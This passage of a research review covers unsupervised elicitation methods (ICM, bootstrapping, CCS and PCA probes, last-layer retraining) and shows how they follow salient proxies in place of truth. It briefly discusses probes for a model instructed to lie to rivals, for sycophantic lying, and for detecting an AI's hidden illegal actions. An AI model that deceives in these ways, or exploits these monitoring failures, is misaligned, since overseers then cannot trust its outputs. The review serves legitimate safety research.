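The first row follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second row reverses every label, which is just as regular, but it conflicts with the wording of the statements, so the model assigns it a lower probability. The third row follows no obvious rule. ICM can tell a rule from its reverse because the claims name the criterion, but CCS cannot.

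The last row shows why ICM has to rule out giving every example the same label. After three statements marked True, a language model predicts True for a fourth, whatever the statement is about. Mutual predictability alone would therefore favor identical labels, which contain no information.

The contradiction count is meant to prevent this. It is 4 in the last row because the double sum counts each contradictory pair twice. With α = 1, the penalty is large enough that the correct labels score higher than the all-True labels, but with α = 50 it is not. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U left many contradictions in the labels, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

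The constraints matter more for some tasks than for others. When Wen and colleagues removed them, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to user requests. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately.

### How the search works

A dataset of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labelings, far too many to try. ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it doesn't get stuck:

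1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples that share a constraint with labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
4. Repair any new contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest U.
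5. Compute Δ, the change in U. Accept the new labels if Δ is positive, and otherwise accept them with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower the "temperature" T and return to step 2.

At step n, the temperature is

T = max(0.01, 10/(1 + 0.99·log n))

A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 percent chance of acceptance at the first step, when T is 10. By step 1,000, T has fallen to about 1.3 and the chance is 2 percent.

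Most new labels lower the score a little, because every term in P is negative. With α = 50, a label to which the model assigns 90 percent probability changes the score by 50·log 0.9, or about −5.3, unless it also makes other labels easier to predict. This probably explains why Wen and colleagues found that a large α can make the search reject too many labels.

The repair in step 4 comes before the decision in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict a wrong one already in the set. Repairing first gives the search a chance to fix the old label before deciding on the new one.

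The eight random labels are a compromise, because the model did little better than chance with none and the search often got trapped when every example had a random label. When Wen and colleagues started with only wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell moderately, which suggests that the search can correct early mistakes.

When the search ends, Wen and colleagues either use the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the base model on them.

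### Results on four tasks

The main experiments use Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the model labels proposed solutions as correct or incorrect. On TruthfulQA, it labels answers as true or false. On Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, it predicts which of two blog posts was written by a man.

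*Golden labels* are labels that a benchmark treats as ground truth. The table gives test accuracy in percent for each source of labels and for CCS. A dash means Wen and colleagues give no exact figure.

| Task | ICM | Golden labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
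| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

ICM scored within about a percentage point of golden labels on all three tasks that had a golden-label score. Without examples or fine-tuning, the base models scored 48 percent on GSM8K, 60 percent on TruthfulQA and 50 percent on Alpaca. ICM also beat labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained on a great deal of human feedback.

The human training labels on Alpaca are noisy because only one person judged each pair, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. ICM's lead of 2.5 points therefore shows that it can beat labels that contain mistakes. Some of those mistakes may be systematic, such as a preference for longer responses, but Wen and colleagues did not separate them from random ones.

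The blog task is meant to represent work that a model does better than people. Five annotators were 60 percent accurate on the test pairs, compared with about 80 percent for ICM. However, a model might reach that accuracy by using a post's topic as a stand-in for the author's gender. Golden labels would reward the same stand-in, so matching them does not show which features the model used.

### A chat assistant without human labels

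Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way with production-grade human labels.

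A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave both assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

The claim in the revised version of the paper is weaker than the one in the first. In the first version, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that the reward model and an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. In the revised version, the Sonnet reward model trained with ICM was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent.

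The assistant experiment used a modified algorithm because thousands of long conversations do not fit in one prompt. The modified algorithm divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the search described above.

### Coherent mistakes and random mistakes

Wen and colleagues tested whether any set of labels as accurate as ICM's would have worked equally well, which could happen if the base model tolerates bad labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used both sets as examples in prompts. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

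Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Random mistakes make the examples harder to interpret because they follow no rule, but ICM's mistakes may follow one close to the intended rule, so the prompt could still describe a single concept.

That explanation is less reassuring when a proxy is involved, because a proxy's mistakes also follow a rule, often a very simple one. The comparison shows that coherent labels are easier for a model to use, but this would be equally true of coherent labels for the wrong criterion.

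In the poem experiment described earlier, which used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM presumably followed some ordinary notion of quality instead of the hidden preference for the sun. But the model was never given the intended criterion, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the claim names the criterion and a more prominent feature competes with it.

### Simpler methods do almost as well

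*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM are responsible for its results by trying several simpler methods on the same datasets.

In *random few-shot* prompting, they put a few examples in the prompt and labeled half of them True and half False at random. They measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels each method recovered:

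(method − zero-shot)/(golden − zero-shot)

If zero-shot accuracy is 50 percent, golden labels reach 70 percent, and a method reaches 65 percent, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap. Random few-shot prompts recovered between 53 and 93 percent, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did about as well as several examples with golden labels.

These gains can't come from the labels, because random labels contain no information about the intended rule. The examples show the model the format and the kind of question. The criterion comes from the wording of the claim, such as "more helpful and harmless", and from what the model learned in pretraining. This evidence suggests that much of ICM's effect on these benchmarks comes from making a base model respond properly to a prompt that already names the intended criterion.

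Random labels did not work on every task. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61 percent with random labels, compared with about 68 percent with golden labels. On the blog task, the model did worse with random labels than with zero-shot prompting.

*Bootstrapping* replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues got zero-shot predictions for some examples, put eight of these into prompts for new examples, and then used the new predictions in longer prompts. They also made the predictions consistent after each round. For example, if two solutions to a math problem had different answers, only the one the model was more confident in could keep the label True.

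This combination recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99 percent with fine-tuning. It never computes mutual predictability, but may increase it indirectly because the model predicts each new label from earlier ones. A researcher who mentored these experiments had already commented on Wen and colleagues' post about ICM, saying they now doubted that mutual predictability was the main reason ICM worked. Wen and colleagues had considered mutual predictability the most important part of the score.

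The near-tie with golden labels also depends on dataset size. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by roughly 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55 percent accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. They argue that a large set of correct labels teaches a model something new, whereas the unsupervised methods can only bring out what it has already learned.

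### Leaked labels and failed reproductions

TruthfulQA is the benchmark in the ICM paper that comes closest to a set of conflict cases. Labeling its questions by what is true often gives different answers from labeling them by what many people believe. An accuracy of 90.9 percent suggests that ICM's labels followed the truth rather than popular belief.

This result may also depend on leaked labels. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the golden labels. Two answers to a question had to receive the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed. If a model confidently labels one answer false, the rule then determines the labels of all the other answers to that question, including those the model might otherwise have mislabelled because of a misconception.

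In one case, the question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the possible answers are London, Rome and Moscow. All three have the golden label False, so the rule requires them to get the same label. They can't all be True, so the rule steers the search toward the right labels even if the model has learned little about European cities.

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results at first, so they reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels removed. This check would not have been enough if the copy still included information about which answers had to match. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

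Shrivastava and colleagues had less success with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60 percent. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Without correct labels, a developer would not know when accuracy had peaked, so she could not stop the search at that point.

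They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts. Language models usually treat the space before a word as part of that word, so the extra space made the prompts unusual. Removing it improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more, so the original results may have understated how well simple prompting works.

ICM is also slow, because checking one new label means recomputing the probability of every label already in the set. This takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 256, or about 33,000, model runs for 256 examples, and about 3.3 million for 2,560. For bootstrapping, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

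### Moral judgments

ICM worked better in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applied it to moral questions with four open models of 7 billion to 70 billion weights. On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

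The results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark with questions from several moral theories. For Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality but only from 49 to 60 percent on utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two situations. This fits the view that ICM's success depends on how readily a model applies the concept.

The correct answers on these benchmarks are crowdworkers' judgments. "This is wrong" and "most people would call this wrong" therefore fit the labels equally well, and we can't tell from a high score which rule ICM found. In the story of the diamond and the vault, a human simulator would also have scored well on a test graded by human judgments.

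Alizadeh and colleagues also checked whether the models affirm human rights equally for 213 social groups. ICM failed on 4.1 percent of the statements, compared with 9.9 percent for chat models. But a search that marked every statement True would apparently have had no failures, so the improvement may partly reflect ICM's tendency to give every example the same label.

### Coherence as regularization

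Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the *coherence* of a list of answers as its total log-probability when a model predicts the answers one after another:

coherence = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Mutual predictability has the same form, except that each answer is predicted from all the others, including later ones.

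In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70 percent are split evenly among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, by 35 to 30 percent, but as a pair they are less popular than mayonnaise on both, by 17.5 to 30 percent. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

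Mutual predictability favors mayonnaise even more strongly. Each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so the pair scores 0, the highest possible value. Mustard and ketchup predict each other with a probability of one half, so they score −2. But suppose one person in a thousand puts honey on both and nobody puts it on just one. Honey would also score 0, although its coherence is about −10, because mutual predictability measures how well the answers predict each other and doesn't account for how likely the whole pattern is.

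The negative of coherence is the number of bits needed to write down the answers, using the model's predictions to compress them. A list that follows a familiar rule takes few bits. Maximizing coherence therefore acts as *regularization*, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a learner from fitting noise. In the theory, the learner chooses the answers with the highest value of

A − √[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

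A is the share of N labeled examples that the answers get right, B is the length of the answers in bits, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

B depends on the *prior*, the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is closest to the distribution that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available because it has learned from the largest sample of data. If so, ICM works because pretraining has already supplied the supervision.

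The paper acknowledges that the theorem gives a worst-case bound, so another method could still do better on typical problems, and that it has not compared coherence with other forms of regularization. The theory also assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.

### Whether the best prior favors the intended rule

A pretrained model may not favor the intended rule over a proxy, even if it is the best available prior. When the labels are confounded, A is 1 for both rules, so the search selects the rule with the shorter description. A proxy such as "what most people would say" may well have a shorter description than the truth, since a good model of human text has to predict popular mistakes too.

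As an invented example, suppose that the true answers take 400 bits and the popular answers take 380. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalties are about 0.635 and 0.619, so the popular answers score higher. If 16 of the 1,000 labeled examples were conflict cases, the popular answers would lose 0.016 in accuracy, just enough for the true answers to score higher. When the prior favors the proxy, the formula selects the true answers only if the labels include enough evidence against the proxy.

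Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a consistent but false set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that such beliefs usually conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. They add that the method may still settle on a falsehood unless the truth is more coherent under the prior than an average set of answers.

This condition is too weak to rule out a strong proxy. If an average set of answers takes 1,000 bits and the true answers take 400, the true answers easily meet the condition, but the search still selects the popular answers if they take 380. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the prior is enough to single out one best answer.

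Qiu and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence. In one, they had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to difficult math problems and wrong but convincing ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it evaluated them one by one, but the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions supported each other. However, the deceptive solutions came from separate attempts to mislead, so they may have had little in common. A proxy applied consistently would be harder to detect this way.

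In the other experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrote each answer in light of the others. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began with "a sacred invitation". This shows that making answers more coherent can spread a feature that nobody asked for, though Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup where the effect was clearest, and the test concerns style rather than accuracy.

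### What ICM would do with confounded data

Like contrast pairs, ICM could not help the developer with her original collection of Spanish code and English prose, because even a perfect search would only return the labels she already had.

If she added unlabeled conflict cases, the two rules would produce different sets of labels, and ICM would have to choose between them. But both sets are consistent and easy to predict once a prompt contains a few dozen examples. Only the word "code" in the claim would favor the intended rule. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a solution to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS, where many features satisfy the same logical constraints. Mutual predictability excludes labels without a pattern, such as coin tosses, but not a second rule that the model also finds natural.

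Published experiments compare ICM with golden labels, noisy human labels, or labels from another model, but none appears to compare it with fine-tuning on labels confounded by a planted proxy. Shrivastava and colleagues note that their own tests were easier because they had no feature more salient than the truth. The closest evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues, who tested bootstrapping and other methods on datasets with such a feature.

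## What happens when a wrong feature is more salient than the truth?

A feature's *salience* is how strongly it stands out to a model under a given method. When a wrong feature is more salient than the truth, methods that have no labels for the task usually follow the wrong feature, even if the prompt names the right one. Canavan and colleagues found this in February 2026 when they tested prompts and probes on datasets with a strong competing feature.

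### The models and methods

Most of the tests use the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without writing out any reasoning first. The methods differ in the information they receive.

| Method | Information it gets |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Only the claim to judge |
| Random few-shot prompt | Examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Examples with labels the model predicted in an earlier round |
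| CCS and PCA probes | Unlabeled contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | True labels for an easier task |
| Golden few-shot prompt, supervised probe (ceilings) | True labels for the task itself |

The easier task is to judge comparisons of two numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". Developers who use *easy-to-hard generalization* hope that a rule learned from easy, reliably labeled examples will also work on hard ones. The list includes bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute than ICM, but not ICM itself.

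Two choices in the setup favor the unsupervised probes. For CCS and PCA, Canavan and colleagues treated whichever end of the probe's scale gave the higher AUROC as "true", so an AUROC of 0.35 counts as 0.65. The baseline probes, which point in random directions, are scored the same way, which makes them a fairer comparison than an AUROC of 0.5. The probes also use the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary math problems, and choosing that layer required true labels.

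### A professor's opinion on a math problem

In the first set of tests, each prompt contained a math problem from GSM8K, one correct solution, one incorrect solution, and the claim that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. Canavan and colleagues added a feature to a randomly chosen solution, so the feature carried no information about which solution was correct. They tested three features separately and compared accuracy with and without each one.

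| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stays within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stays within 2 points |

Following the professor is not obviously a mistake, because nothing in the prompt indicates that he picks his answers at random, and in most text a professor's answer is good evidence. The same would be true of following a mistaken expert consensus, but these methods would need to avoid that kind of error on tasks beyond human ability.

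### Why a feature unrelated to the truth can win

A method with true labels can learn to ignore the professor's opinion. He agrees with right and wrong answers equally often, so his opinion cancels out when a probe compares the average activations for true and false claims. Without labels, a method can't learn that his opinion is unrelated to the truth.

CCS and PCA tend to follow whichever feature separates the two answers more widely. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, that feature was Alice's opinion. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe version of ICM's mutual predictability, which performed about as well as CCS on standard datasets. The researchers attribute this to both methods rewarding a wide gap between the two answers.

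The competing feature can do damage without completely replacing the truth. As an invented example, suppose that correctness moves a probe's score by 1 toward the right answer, the professor moves it by some amount toward his answer, and everything else adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Effect of the professor | Accuracy when he is right | Accuracy when he is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
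| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% |

In this example, a 10-point drop in average accuracy means that the professor's opinion affects the probe's answers as much as correctness does, and that the probe's accuracy is at chance when he is wrong. The average is higher because his opinion raises accuracy on the other half of the questions, where he is right. A drop of "more than 10 points" on average can therefore include a much larger drop on the questions he gets wrong.

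### When the prompt names one of two features

The next tests use features that occur naturally in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with labels for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two sets of labels are uncorrelated. To ask about one property at a time, Canavan and colleagues followed each statement with a claim that it was either factually correct or left-wing.

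They did the same with Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, using toxicity and sexual explicitness. The table shows which labels the predictions matched.

| Feature named in the prompt | What most methods followed | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Toxicity | Toxicity | None reported |
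| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, about as much or more | Bootstrapped prompting |

Ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions, matched factual correctness better than political leaning. Even in a model of this size, the activations therefore contained some information about the correctness of political claims that the other methods did not use.

The result for Civil Comments is weaker, because some methods matched the two sets of labels about equally well. The exceptions also differ by dataset. Bootstrapping followed political leaning on LIAR, and the PCA ensembles still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments.

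Most of these probes followed the competing feature, even though they used activations from the last token, which comes after the claim that names the criterion. The position of the activations therefore doesn't explain this result, though it may explain why naming a feature in the instruction hardly affected probes in the feature-strength study, where the activations came from the passage.

### Is salience the right explanation?

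Calling a feature salient partly restates the results. Canavan and colleagues infer that the professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation because it reduces accuracy more, so salience cannot independently explain the drop. The feature-strength study avoided some of this circularity by predicting the outcomes of held-out contests and by measuring activation differences directly. A similar measurement on LIAR could show whether political leaning changes the activations more than factual correctness does.

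Salience also cannot be a single property of the model, because bootstrapping and PCA ensembles did not follow the same features as the other methods.

The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of a chat version of the same Llama model. Truth became easy to read in the early to middle layers for simple facts about cities, but much later for arithmetic. The layer that suits CCS on math problems may therefore be a poor one for political facts. Layer choice cannot explain why the prompting methods also failed, since they use the model's output.

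Canavan and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning or the methods from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their results show that doing without labels does not solve the problem of salience, but they do not show that fine-tuning would have avoided it. Fine-tuned models also tended to learn the stronger feature when researchers gave them confounded labels.

### Unbalanced training sets

A developer looking for rare failures will have mostly good examples and few bad ones. This should hurt CCS and PCA, because subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations weakens the truth signal in an unbalanced set. The signal should vanish when the training claims are all true or all false, so both methods should do equally badly at either extreme.

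When the GSM8K training set contained only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that false claims differ in how false they are, contrary to the argument's assumption. Some wrong solutions contain blatant errors and others subtle ones, so their activations may still vary along the truth direction after the subtraction, while those of correct solutions may vary less.

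The favorable case doesn't help the developer much because most of her examples are good. She could get rough labels from a zero-shot prompt and resample the data until both classes are equally common. Canavan and colleagues suggest this but warn that it could run into the other problems they describe. For example, if the zero-shot prompt follows a proxy, she would balance the data on the proxy instead of the intended label.

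### Confidence on questions without a right answer

Some questions have no right answer, or none that the model can determine, and a good method should give them intermediate scores. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and measured

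relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on math and P for the scores on political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. If the variances are 4 and 1 and the averages are equal, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80 percent. If G and P have the same distribution, it is 50 percent.

Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math questions. A supervised probe trained to give the political claims a score of 0.5 did well, so the activations differed between the two kinds of question.

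Relative confidence can be low without overconfidence if the average scores for math and politics are far apart. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, moving the averages 4 points apart lowers relative confidence from 80 to 31 percent, even though the political scores are no more spread out. The averages moved apart in this way with CCS, which separated math from politics instead of true from false. The artificial mixture of the two topics made that mistake easy.

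Bootstrapping is a clearer case of overconfidence. It was accurate on math but treated the political claims like ordinary factual questions. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their shorter account of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that bootstrapping ended up labeling all the liberal answers correct. A slight initial lean can grow from round to round until it determines every label.

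### Combining many probes

One proposed remedy is to combine many probes, in the hope that some track the truth even if the most prominent one does not. Canavan and colleagues built *ensembles* of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components of the contrast pairs. They scored each ensemble with a weighted sum of its probes' scores and tried two ways of setting the weights.

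*Consensus weighting* uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, with a weight of 1 if a probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. Without these weights, probes that point in opposite directions would cancel out. However, a shared proxy also makes probes agree, so if most of them respond to the professor, the ensemble will too.

*Easy-to-hard weighting* uses the labeled number comparisons. Each probe gets a weight proportional to

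exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

where AUROC is its score on the easy task. Three probes with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would get about 87, 12 and 2 percent of the total weight. A probe that only detects the professor's opinion should score about 0.5, since no professor appears in the number comparisons, and would have little influence.

Large ensembles dilute this advantage. If one probe scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.5, the good probe gets only 30 percent of the weight. Probes whose scores vary widely also have a larger effect on the sum. Canavan and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling every probe to the same variance, but this worsened the results on the professor test.

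Ensembles did better than other methods on some tests, most clearly on LIAR, but not reliably. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve results on the professor test either, perhaps because the professor names a different number in each problem, so his opinions do not form neat clusters as "Banana" and "Shed" do.

### Adding easy labels to an unsupervised loss

The other remedy trains a single probe on both kinds of data:

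L = L_CCS(hard, unlabeled) + λ·L_supervised(easy, labeled)

The constant λ sets the weight of the easy labels. Many directions have a low CCS loss on the hard examples, including one that tracks the professor and one that tracks correctness. The direction that tracks the professor does not help classify number comparisons, so training on the easy labels should steer the probe toward the one that tracks correctness. The unlabeled examples should keep the probe from using features that only work for comparing numbers.

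This depends on the model representing truth in roughly the same direction for both tasks. The combined loss sometimes gave better results than either part alone, but it did not do well on LIAR or Civil Comments. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments on those datasets, the probe had to transfer from comparing numbers to judging politics or sexual content, which are very different tasks.

### Easy labels can be confounded too

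The number comparisons contain a confound of their own. They have the form "x is larger than y", so "the statement is true" and "the first number is larger" both fit every label. Statements with "smaller than" would be the conflict cases. Canavan and colleagues got similar results in preliminary tests that added other factual datasets to the easy set, so this confound may not be the main reason the probe failed to transfer.

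The same problem occurs with facts about cities. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", which are true when the city and country match. In negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", a match makes the statement false. Probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, so they had apparently learned to detect the match. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. Even in those layers, probes transferred much worse when the model had to count or calculate to tell whether a statement was true.

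Held-out easy examples would not expose such a mistake. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave a Llama model a secret bit (0 or 1) and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same label. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations, one for each of two wordings of the instruction, then tested both probes on one of those wordings. Both were 100 percent accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other 0.080.

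Adding labeled rival conversations to the training data separates the two rules. In the main comparison, probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer in all ten combinations of model and training. This was an easy test, because these probes had about twice as many training examples and the prompt stated the bit outright. Still, the result suggests that labels for conflict cases can separate the rules when more labels for easy cases cannot.

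*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input give alone. Under this comparison, some well-known claims about what language models represent held up, but features of the text largely explained the results behind others. A developer could compute this floor for her easy examples before relying on a probe trained on them.

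Easy labels may also transfer less well in the chat models that companies deploy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred better between general truth and sycophantic lying in base models than in chat models. Since Canavan and colleagues tested only base models, their results may overstate how well easy labels work for detecting sycophancy in an assistant.

### Failures without warning

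The researchers could see all these failures only because they had the true labels. A developer who uses unsupervised elicitation to find an AI's illegal actions that people would miss has no such labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that her method could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are catastrophic.

Standard benchmarks and agreement between methods would not help much as substitutes for true labels. Good benchmark results are weak evidence because the same methods do well on ordinary math problems and then follow the professor. On LIAR, a developer could have found that CCS, bootstrapping and an easy-to-hard probe agreed, and concluded that the methods were tracking facts when they were tracking politics.

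Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended application, including a feature more salient than the truth. They add that a method could pass such tests and still fail on a real task with a different salient feature. In their own results, for example, a developer who chose a method by its performance on LIAR would have picked an ensemble of PCA probes, which would have classified Civil Comments by toxicity instead of sexual explicitness.

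## Does the intended concept survive inside a model trained on the proxy?

The intended concept often survives, at least in the small models researchers have tested. A linear probe can often extract the right answer from the activations of a model whose output is wrong. But many of these experiments train the probe on labels that already separate the intended rule from the proxy, so they show only that the activations still contain the information (*survival*). Extracting it with the confounded labels the trainer has (*recovery*) works less reliably.

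Suppose the developer in the code example has already fine-tuned her classifier and found that it relies on language. She may be able to repair it with little work if the model still represents code internally, but if training has erased the concept, she has to start again from the base model.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether the intended concept survives in image and text classifiers. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier should tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

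Their method is called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away its final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores.
3. Freeze the rest and train a new final layer on a small set in which every combination of label and proxy is equally common.

Step 3 amounts to using clean labels to train a linear probe on a fine-tuned model. Kirichenko and colleagues report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and proxy where the classifier is least accurate. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on this measure even if its average accuracy is high.

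They also repeated the experiment after removing the rare combinations ("minority groups") from the step 1 data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after retraining the last layer.

| Dataset | Intended rule | Proxy | All training data | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 31.9 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 21.7 → 89.0 |
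| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate logically | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 66.0 → 73.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 8.4 → 66.5 |

The last column is closest to the developer's problem. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the reduced training data contained no conflict cases, yet a new final layer could still recover much of the intended rule from the networks' features. On CelebA, the researchers removed only blond men, so women with other hair colors still contradicted the gender rule. The gains were smaller on MultiNLI.

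Retraining took little data. Kirichenko and colleagues built a balanced set by keeping all of the smallest group and cutting the others to the same size. This gave about 500 images for Waterbirds and about 3,700 examples for MultiNLI, which has six groups, the smallest with 613 examples. Average accuracy fell, from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds, because the background predicts the bird in most images.

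Another test shows why the repair works. A network trained on Waterbirds without conflict cases had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 percent on ordinary images, but 94 percent when the researchers replaced the background with plain gray. The network could recognize the bird, but the background had outweighed it. A whole image's class score was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which resembles the additivity assumed in the earlier derivation of probe strength.

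Much of the surviving knowledge on Waterbirds came from pretraining. A new final layer on a pretrained image model that had never seen the Waterbirds training set reached 88.7 percent, while DFR on a network without pretraining reached only 53.9 percent. The order was reversed on CelebA. Pretrained features alone reached 73.1 percent and a network without pretraining reached 85.0 percent, so that network seems to have learned a good deal about hair color from the biased training set.

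Ordinary fine-tuning also did fairly well with clean labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole pretrained network on the balanced set alone, it reached 89.3 percent on Waterbirds and 84.4 percent on CelebA, about four points below DFR in each case. So these results are evidence that the concept survives and that a few hundred balanced labels are valuable, but they are little evidence of how a probe would do with the original labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 follow-up that doesn't need a balanced set because it weights held-out training examples by their loss. This would presumably still fail if those examples included no conflict cases.

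### Did the probe find the concept or learn it?

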